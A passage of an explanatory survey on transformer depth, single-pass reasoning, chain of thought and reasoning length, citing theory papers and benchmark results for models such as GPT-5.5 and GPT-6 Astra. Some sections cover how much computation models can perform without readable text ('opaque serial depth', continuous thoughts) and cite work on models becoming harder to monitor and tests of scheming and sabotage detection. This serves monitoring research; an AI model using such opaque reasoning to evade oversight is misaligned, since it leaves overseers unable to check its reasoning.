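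If the usual conjectures hold, repeating a block log *n* times can therefore compute more than writing log *n* tokens can. This comparison counts successive steps rather than total arithmetic. Each repetition processes all *n* input tokens, while each written token adds a pass for only one token. A chain of *n* tokens that writes out each running product can therefore use less total arithmetic than the looped model, although it takes far more successive steps.

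### Problems that need many more steps

Some problems need more than logarithmic depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem as inherently serial if no polynomial-size threshold circuit can solve it in depth equal to a fixed power of log *n*, such as (log *n*)³. By this definition, the A5 problem and graph connectivity are parallel, even though they probably need more than constant depth.

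A better example of a serial problem is predicting the cells of Rule 110, a cellular automaton. The automaton starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and produces new rows one at a time. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules describe the whole system. No one knows a general way to find a cell in row *N* that is much faster than working through the rows in order. The problem is P-complete, meaning every problem in P can be translated into it, so a shallow circuit for it would give shallow circuits for all of P.

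Liu and colleagues argue that predicting the motion of many colliding bodies is inherently serial, because a suitable arrangement of billiard balls can imitate any computer. They extend the claim to planning and answering mathematical questions, but there it is a hypothesis about a broad category of problems. They acknowledge that the claim concerns the hardest cases. Most of the questions people ask may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

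*Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that extra layers greatly improved small transformers' predictions of cellular automata, while extra width barely helped. The models were given ten successive rows from an automaton and had to infer its rule to predict a later row. A 4-layer model reached 95% accuracy on the next row, 40% on the one after that, and less than 25% three or four rows ahead.

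However, gains from depth levelled off after about six layers, and the theory does not explain why. Four is a fixed number of updates, so a network of constant depth can carry them out. Rodkin and colleagues estimate that four layers could in principle carry out two or three updates. The failures seem to come at least partly from training.

### Conjectures, long inputs and worst cases

The limits on A5 and graph connectivity rest on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, which still appears to be open in December 2026. It was open in August, since a proof would also have shown that TC0 ≠ P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta describe as unsettled. AI systems have proved many results in complexity theory since then. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, highlights some of those that OpenAI released in October. None of the highlighted results separates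 TC0 from NC1.

In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof shows that circuits made only of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. The result does not apply directly to threshold circuits, because they work on individual bits and can do things that additions and multiplications of whole numbers can't.

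Widely used conjectures can also turn out to be false. For more than twenty years, theorists based hardness results on the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that a basic problem in logic requires exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in October that the hypothesis is false. This is a reason to state the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1 every time, though it is not evidence against it. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the theoretical barrier to solving A5 at fixed depth would disappear.

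Transformers can't compute the permanent, and this limit doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Eric Allender's 1999 proof that uniform TC0 circuits can't compute it, and Chiang's theorem places transformers in the same uniform class. But this gives little support to the argument about System 2, because no one knows a fast way to compute the permanent even with serial computation, so a few more layers would be unlikely to solve it.

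Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't show at what length a particular model fails. The theorems concern what happens as *n* grows without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that the theorems don't rule out transformers solving hard problems when *n* is small. Real models have a maximum input length, and the length that a given depth can handle grows exponentially with the number of layers. Nobody has proved that a 32-layer transformer must fail on 200 permutations. The theorems also show only that a model fails on some inputs, not on most.

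*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact limit for a simplified transformer that takes a table of a graph's edges and outputs which vertices are connected. With *L* layers, the model can be correct on every graph in which the shortest route between any two connected vertices has at most 3ᴸ edges. If its weights can't be negative, it fails on some graphs where a shortest route has 3ᴸ + 1 edges. The limit is 9 edges for two layers and 27 for three, and it would be about 1.9 quadrillion for 32. The number of layers needed depends on the length of these routes rather than the number of vertices, although the model's width has to grow with the number of vertices.

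### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a version of graph connectivity. The model received a list of one-way edges, a starting vertex and a goal, and had to name the next vertex on a route to the goal. The researchers generated as many examples as they needed and trained 6-layer transformers on 883 million graphs with up to 41 vertices.

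The result depended heavily on the training graphs. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away. A model trained on these did badly when it had to look further ahead, even at distances that sometimes occurred in its training data. The researchers then designed graphs in which every distance up to 20 steps was equally common and shortcuts didn't work. A model trained on these was almost perfect on all the test sets. Another model, trained only on distances of up to 12 steps, was 96% accurate at 14 steps but only 53% accurate at 17.

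To see how the successful models worked, the researchers altered individual attention weights and traced the effects. For each vertex, the models kept a set of the vertices reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so they could double in size from one layer to the next. The models had learned much the same doubling method that appears in the proofs.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that, in the tests with 8 layers, the share of training runs that learned the task fell as the graphs grew, almost to zero on the largest. On graphs of 31 vertices, models with more parameters didn't need less training. The models had enough layers, because eight layers that each double the distance covered can trace a route of 256 steps, which is longer than any route in a graph of that size. The models were tiny, and the researchers accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

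On the A5 task, by contrast, trained models needed roughly the depth the theory predicted. One likely reason is that their training supplied the correct running product at every position. The graph models were given only the next vertex, and had to learn all of the intermediate steps without supervision.

The kind of graph also affects whether transformers learn connectivity. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that models became almost perfect on grid-shaped graphs but did not generalise on graphs made of separate chains. Ye and colleagues found a similar failure and worked out a cause. They trained 2-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, and the models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but almost never got the whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices. The longest route in such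 a chain has 9 edges, the most that two layers of the simplified model can handle.

The models had learned the shortcut of guessing that two vertices are connected if both have many edges. Ye and colleagues showed that the simplified model learns this shortcut when too many of the training graphs have routes longer than 3ᴸ. It can't solve those graphs properly, so training reinforces a guess that is often right. When the researchers removed such graphs from the training data, both the simplified model and standard transformers learned the proper method. Training a network on problems that need more layers than it has can therefore stop it from learning to solve the ones it has enough layers for.

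## How far current models reason in a single forward pass

Researchers test models directly by making them answer at once, because the theorems about fixed depth don't give the problem length at which a particular model starts to fail. They instruct the model to give only the answer, restrict the format of its output, and check that it wrote no reasoning first. The main results usually come from questions with short answers, since every extra token adds a forward pass.

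### Time horizons without written reasoning

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers often convert them to human time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition maths without chain of thought (CoT), and that horizons had been doubling every nine months.

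The choice of problems matters because a model may have memorised the answers. On well-known competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without reasoning, and did about as well on hard ones as on easy ones. This suggests memorisation, because a model that works out its answers should fail more often on harder problems. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 problems, mostly easy or from obscure contests, on which accuracy fell smoothly with difficulty.

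Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe a much broader study, which they and their colleagues published in June 2026 as the paper *Think Fast*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that cover maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and questions related to AI safety. For each question they estimated how long a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper. Then they fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

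*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *s* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes (95% confidence interval 50 seconds to 62 minutes). Time horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (interval 167 to 691 days). If the trend continued, they would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even at the slowest rate in that interval, they would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030.

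Greenblatt's doubling time of nine months, or about 274 days, is shorter than 373 days but well within the interval. Some of the difference probably comes from the subject matter. Greenblatt tested only maths, while Ward and colleagues pooled many subjects, with doubling times that ranged from 246 to 387 days by subject. Time horizons grow faster when models may write out their reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR found that, under this condition, they doubled every 182 days on software tasks. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which accounts for most of the progress since.

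The human times are the weakest part of the method. Ward and colleagues had measurements for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. With measured times alone, the doubling time was 349 days, with an interval of 166 to 1,883 days. Almost all of the tasks longer than half an hour in the main set came from one benchmark, so the long end of the curve depends heavily on it.

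As a check, they used a second measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how long humans take. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing, attempted each question eight times, and they measured difficulty as the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days (341 to 571).

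Neither measure counts serial steps. A person looking for the largest of 500 numbers has to read them one after another, which takes minutes, while a transformer can compare them in parallel in a few layers. Some of the benchmark questions also test recall of facts, and a person might take a long time to work out an answer that a model has memorized. A horizon of 3 minutes therefore doesn't mean GPT-5.5 does 3 minutes' worth of step-by-step thinking in one pass. But the estimates may be too low, since models trained to reason in writing have little training in answering immediately.

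### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, broke the trend within months. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that put Astra's horizon on competition maths without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

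AISI returned to the subject in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news article about that work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and that no earlier model tested had solved problems estimated to take more than 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers more ground. It repeats 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks with Astra, which did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them. The gains were very uneven:

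| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following a chain of up to ten links | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The comparison isn't perfect, because Astra got a different prompt, which told it to answer from immediate recall, and one attempt per question instead of eight. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

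These scores were hard to turn into a time horizon because Astra got at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite has few long tasks on which it could fail. The fitted curve was so flat that it predicted 80% success on one-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of two and a half hours. To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the horizon to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, the horizon was 9 minutes. They concluded that it is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

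A reader of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected to the imaginary benchmarks. The data don't show that Astra would fail every task above two hours, and its success doesn't fall with task length in the way the curve requires. The reader preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would be above 8 minutes. This seems safer, because the estimates varied widely on the 16 benchmarks that allowed a separate one, from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions. A single number therefore depends mostly on the choice of benchmarks.

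Still, 8 minutes already exceeds the earlier trend's projection for 2028, and 15 to 40 minutes is roughly its projection for 2030. An estimate of the limit based on what models could do in early 2026 would have been too low.

### Questions with several hops

Multi-hop questions give a closer estimate of how many serial steps a model can perform. In a two-hop question, the model needs one fact to look up another. For example, which element's atomic number is the age at which Leonhard Euler died? Euler died at 76, and element 76 is osmium.

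To answer in one pass, a model has to obtain 76 in its earlier layers and use it to recall osmium in its later ones. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in the feedforward blocks of particular layers. If the block that links 76 to osmium comes before the layer at which the model obtains 76, the model can fail even though it has learned both facts. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the model writes "76" and then starts again from the first layer. In earlier experiments, Greenblatt found that models were poor at recalling several facts in one pass but improved when the prompt repeated the question.

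Many two-hop questions also have shortcuts. A model asked for the country of Albert Einstein's birth city can answer "Germany" without first identifying the city as Ulm, because texts often mention Einstein and Germany together. A useful test therefore has to combine facts that hardly anyone has combined before.

Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions of this sort in September 2026 and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. One asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave their name to the airport of a certain capital, and different versions of the question identify the capital more or less directly:

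| Starting point | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The final steps are the same in every version, so Astra must have learned the facts they require. It fails more often when it has to find the starting point first, as it would if the number of successive steps it can perform were limited. The samples are small (20 or 50 per version), and the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be due to chance. Subramani's rough summary is that when one or more of the facts are somewhat rare, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol can manage two or three.

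Astra's lead probably doesn't come from memorised answers, because Subramani made up many of the questions. The results also show that a time horizon is a poor measure of how many reasoning steps a model can do. Astra's estimated horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, yet Subramani estimates that a person who knows the facts could answer even the questions Astra gets wrong in under two minutes.

Astra followed chains of up to ten links perfectly in the *Think Fast* suite. The difference may arise because a model can join links in parallel when they are all written in the prompt. With the doubling method described earlier for graphs, ten links then take only four rounds. This is harder with facts stored in the model's weights, because which fact to look up next depends on the result of the previous lookup.

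### Filler tokens and parallel work

Even without writing any reasoning, a model can do better if it gets meaningless tokens before it answers. These can be filler tokens, which are ordinary text such as dots or a count from 1 to 300, or pause tokens, which are special tokens that the model learns to use in training.

Suppose a 32-layer model processes a question followed by 300 filler tokens. At every layer, the model has 300 more positions for computing partial results. At layer 10, different filler tokens could hold different column sums of 4,817 × 6,392, and at layer 11 attention could gather them all at another token. But the model would still need more layers to handle the carries, and no path from the question to the answer has more than 32 layers. The filler text doesn't depend on what the model computes, so it can't bring results from the top layer back to the bottom.

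Filler tokens therefore add parallel computation but no serial depth. Like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, they can't enable a fixed-depth transformer to solve problems outside TC0. They can still help with problems inside TC0 if the model has enough layers but too little parallel computation without them.

Language models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens unless they were trained to use them, which researchers managed on one narrow algorithmic task. Greenblatt later found that repeating the problem substantially improves recent models' accuracy on maths, and filler also helps. Opus 4.5's accuracy on the set of 907 problems rose from 45% to 51% when each problem was followed by a count from 1 to 300. Repeating the problem several times also gave 51%. This gain corresponds to a time horizon about 1.3 times as long.

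Greenblatt tried different descriptions of the filler, and they made almost no difference. This suggests that the gain doesn't come from the prompt's wording, for example from a mention of extra space to think that cues a more careful answer. The type of filler didn't matter much either, with dots giving 50% and scrambled Latin 51%. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with the arithmetic.

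Astra gains more from filler tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that 500 of them raised its accuracy on competition maths by 12 percentage points, from 77% to almost 90%, and that 1,000 did no better. The benefit was under 4 points on graduate-level science questions. On one test of strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

If meaningless tokens can extend a model's time horizon, part of the growth in time horizons since 2024 may come from models making better use of parallel computation, including on the tokens of the question itself.

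### Opaque serial depth

Tests can only measure how a model performs on the tasks researchers try, so an upper limit on the number of successive steps it can perform has to come from its architecture. In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can run without passing through readable text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later worked out a detailed version.

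Redwood's method treats the model as a circuit whose gates each take two 32-bit numbers and output one. Such gates can add up *m* numbers in ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ rounds, by pairing them off like the permutations in the A5 task. Each layer of a transformer contains several sums over the width of the model, *d*, and one over the tokens in the context, *n*. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, this comes to roughly

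depth = *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17).

A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 32 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,560. Changes to the model affect this number very differently:

| Change | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2,560 |
| 300 filler tokens within the same context | 2,560 |
| 1,000 tokens of written reasoning within the same context | 2,560 |
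| Twice the context | 2,592 |
| Twice the width | 2,688 |
| Twice the layers | 5,120 |
| All layers applied three times per token | 7,680 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 2,560,000 |

Written reasoning doesn't increase the count of serial steps a model takes without readable output, because the count restarts at every readable token. Continuous thoughts are internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself instead of written tokens. Since nobody can read them, the count keeps growing with each pass that produces one.

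Redwood counts a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. Reasoning that becomes garbled later in training still counts as readable, so the measure describes the architecture rather than how legible the text is. Redwood calculates a high depth for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro but considers this a flaw in the definition, because the depth comes from long chains of very small calculations.

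No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the maximum has grown little in recent years. Redwood doesn't know the depths of closed models, but would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep. If none are, time horizons up to GPT-5.5 grew mostly because models did more with a similar number of layers. That would fit the evidence from small transformers, which often fail to learn everything their depth allows.

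Astra may be different. Some people think it is a looped transformer, though the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka treats this as a rumour. Redwood says the cause of Astra's change is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Subramani notes that OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence, but argues that this explains nothing, because something specific must let the model look up more facts in succession.

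Subramani suspects that Astra loops, running some of its layers more than once, even though its depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Going through the layers a second time would give the model another chance to look up facts stored in the early ones, which multi-hop questions require. If Astra does loop, its results reflect what repeating a few layers can add more than what an ordinary transformer can do in one pass.

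## Adding steps before the answer: written and continuous thoughts

A language model can take more serial steps without more layers by writing intermediate results before its answer. Each token of this chain of thought becomes input to the next forward pass, so a result that reached the top layer in one pass can enter the bottom layer in the next.

### How written tokens add depth

Suppose a model with *L* layers writes *T* tokens of reasoning and then a one-token answer. The longest path from the question to the answer goes up through all the layers, back to the bottom by way of the first written token, up through the layers again, and so on. Its length is

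(*T* + 1) × *L* layers.

With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the computation passes through 32,032 layers instead of 32. Feng, Zhang and colleagues call this number the effective depth in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). As explained earlier, filler tokens don't increase it.

A simple example is the parity of a bit string, which is whether the string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A model can write the parity of everything up to each bit:

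| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token written | odd | even | even | odd | odd | even | odd |

The model computes each token from only the previous token and one more bit, so a string of 7,000 bits takes more passes than a string of seven, but the passes are no harder.

Parity is the same problem as the light switch described earlier, so a transformer of fixed depth can in principle solve it in one pass, but trained transformers struggle with it on long strings. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that this happens because changing any single bit changes the answer. Transformers can represent such functions on long inputs only with very finely balanced weights, which training seldom finds. Chain of thought can therefore help even on problems that don't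 require more depth.

Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits using shortened chains that kept only every *k*-th running parity. The models succeeded when each written step covered no more than about three bits. Replacing the running parities with dots helped much less, even with far more dots than bits.

### What chains of different lengths can compute

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing about *T* tokens, one per gate. The vector that marks each position also records the type of the next gate and where its two inputs come from. Attention fetches the two values, the feedforward block applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a 0 or a 1 that later passes can read. Each pass computes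 only one gate, however deep the circuit is. A polynomial number of tokens is therefore enough for every problem in P.

That construction needs different weights for each input length because it stores a different circuit for each one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, instead had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes a token for each step of the machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that, to find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the earlier movements, finds the last step at which the machine was in the same place, and reads what the machine wrote there.

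This gives a scale of what a transformer can solve for an input of length *n*:

| Length of the chain | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little or nothing new |
| Proportional to *n* | Every regular language, including the A5 problem |
| Proportional to *n*² | Graph connectivity, even with one-way edges |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved upper limits on what a chain of thought can compute. A Turing machine can reproduce a chain of *t* tokens in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, so a chain whose length is proportional to *n* can't solve anything that needs much more than quadratic time. Their constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of normalising vectors. They add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical, and the polynomial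 could be *n*¹⁰, for example.

Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with five layers can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out the steps, and that one with four layers can solve systems of linear equations in the same way. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, which keeps the number of distinct tokens finite. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can do either task at every length without writing out the steps.

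Small trained models behave as these theorems suggest. Li and colleagues trained transformers to combine permutations of five objects. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly around 20%, which is what guessing gives. A chain also supplies more information during training, so to control for this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same running results without feeding them back in as input. These models did much worse than the ones that wrote a chain, especially when they had few layers, so most of the difference probably comes from the extra serial steps.

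Amiri and colleagues proved that computing parity, multiplying, finding a median and deciding whether a path exists between two vertices in a graph all need chains of thought at least proportional in length to the input. They proved this for hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the token with the highest score.

For parity, the argument starts by fixing some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each token's vector then depends on only a limited number of the bits that are still free. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing the bits that its tokens depend on determines the whole chain, and so the answer, while many other bits remain free. But flipping any one of those free bits changes the parity, so a chain that short can't compute it.

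This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It doesn't strictly apply to real transformers, because their softmax attention can average over many tokens, but the chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini wrote for parity also grew at least in proportion to the input's length.

### Longer problems than those in training

To be useful, a model must also learn such a method from fairly short examples and apply it to longer ones. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requirement can cancel a chain's theoretical benefit. With a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking position, chains that reliably extend to longer inputs can solve only problems in TC0, the class that already limits transformers without a chain.

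The result applies to an idealised learner that picks the simplest model that fits its training data, so it doesn't prove that real training must fail. But the same theory has predicted fairly well on which tasks transformers generalise to longer inputs.

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations as obstacles. One is copying long strings, which requires repeatedly finding the right place in the text, and the other is finding the most recent of several entries about the same thing. Imitating a Turing machine requires both. To address the first, they give every position its own label, called a signpost token. To address the second, they have the model record changes instead of values. For example, if a variable starts at 0 and the text records five changes from 0 to 1 and four from 1 to 0, the model can determine by counting that the variable is now 1, without finding the latest entry.

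They proved that the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length if it has an unlimited supply of signposts. The length of the chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. A finite supply is enough for a real model because it has a maximum context length.

They also trained 25-million-parameter transformers on problems of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. On parity, the models handled problems twice the training length when they recorded changes, but failed with an ordinary chain of thought. For permutations of five objects, signposts extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and combining them with recorded changes improved it further. Three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters generally did better on long problems when the examples in their prompts used numbers as signposts. However, most real problems don't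 come with an obvious list of positions to label.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that ordinary gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a changing state using a chain of thought, even on problems as hard as A5. If exactly one action leads from each state to each other state, as with turning a dial, the model can solve much longer problems than it saw in training. But with permutations, many different actions move cup 2 to place 4, and the model's attention spreads to irrelevant parts of the text, so it can only solve problems up to a constant multiple of the training length.

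Huang and colleagues reach longer problems by training the model on its own solutions. Each round doubles the number of steps it can handle, up to a maximum, so seven rounds would take it from 8 steps to 1,024. The proof gives each step its own identifier, so the vocabulary grows with the problem, as it does with signposts. The result is therefore consistent with the barrier that Kraus and colleagues found.

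### One long chain or many short ones

A user can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, instead of letting the model write for longer. The attempts can run at the same time, but none can build on another's results. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on graph connectivity.

In their simplest example, a graph consists of two separate lines of vertices with shuffled labels, and the model has to identify which of two endpoints is on the same line as the starting vertex. They assumed that a chain works like a series of queries, each revealing the neighbours of one vertex. If each line has 20 edges, 19 queries are always enough to find the answer, but 9 or fewer do no better than random guessing.

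They then designed graphs with a series of *d* intersections, each with a short and a long path to the next. A search with enough steps to take the long paths nearly always succeeds. A search with about three-quarters as many steps has to guess well at most intersections, and its advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially as *d* grows, so majority voting needs exponentially many short chains to match one long chain.

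The exponential gap depends on treating a chain as a series of queries. Without that assumption, Mirtaheri and colleagues proved a weaker result that relies on a standard conjecture: one chain of polynomial length solves the problem, while a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length stays close to 50% accuracy. Their experiments were consistent with this. For both small transformers trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, over some range of chain lengths, shortening the chain slightly required many more attempts to compensate.

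Repeated attempts are more useful when each has some chance of success and a program can check whether an answer is correct. If 5% of attempts succeed, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including a correct one. Short chains also require less computation per token, because attention has less text to process.

### How models learn when to stop reasoning

Users first obtained chains of thought with prompts such as "let's think step by step" or with worked examples. Newer reasoning models learn to write them through reinforcement learning. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek described for R1 in 2025, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, mostly according to whether its final answer is correct. The attempt's advantage is

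*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training then makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the correct attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have an advantage of −0.58.

Training can lengthen a model's reasoning even though the formula has no term for length. The model ends its reasoning by writing a special marker, so stopping is one more next-token prediction. If longer attempts are correct more often, training makes the marker less likely to appear early. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Chains also lengthened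 when Mirtaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning on graph connectivity.

This partly avoids the problem De Neys raised about knowing in advance that a question needs thought. The model can continue or stop after every token, based on everything it has written so far.

Training that rewards only correct answers does not discourage long reasoning. Developers can subtract a small amount from the reward for each token, but too large a penalty teaches the model to give up on hard problems. The methods in *e1* and *CODA*, described earlier, aim to shorten reasoning mainly on easy problems. Many developers also let users choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini had low, medium and high effort settings, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Later models adjust the amount of reasoning more on their own. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November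 2025, it reported that the reasoning version was about twice as fast as its predecessor on the quickest tasks and about twice as slow on the slowest.

More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. Some Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned longer, because they used the irrelevant details in their reasoning. Extra tokens add serial steps, but they also give a model more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

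### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known evidence that reasoning models misjudge how much to think comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging blocks.

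"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, including those in solutions the models wrote while reasoning but didn't give as their answer.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero with or without it. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they began to fail completely, they wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

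The reasoning text also changed with puzzle size. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the solution late. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions it considered were correct.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began as something of a joke. Alex Lawsen wrote it with the help of a Claude model, and some of its calculations were wrong. But it made two serious objections. First, the models had to write out every move, and the largest puzzles need more moves than the token limit allows. Second, some of the river puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people, yet a model scored zero for not solving these puzzles.

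The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, so the results for those sizes should be ignored. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

The token limit can't explain why the models started to fail at around eight disks. If each move takes seven tokens, the 255 moves for eight disks need fewer than 2,000 tokens. The limit does rule out a full list of moves for 15 disks, which would need about 229,000 tokens.

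Occasional wrong moves are a better explanation. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve eight disks in 77% of attempts, ten disks in 36%, and 15 disks practically never. At 99% per move, it will solve eight disks only 8% of the time. A low, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. Training may have caused that, since long attempts at problems a model never solves earn no reward.

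Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could carry it out step by step, which Apple's test required.

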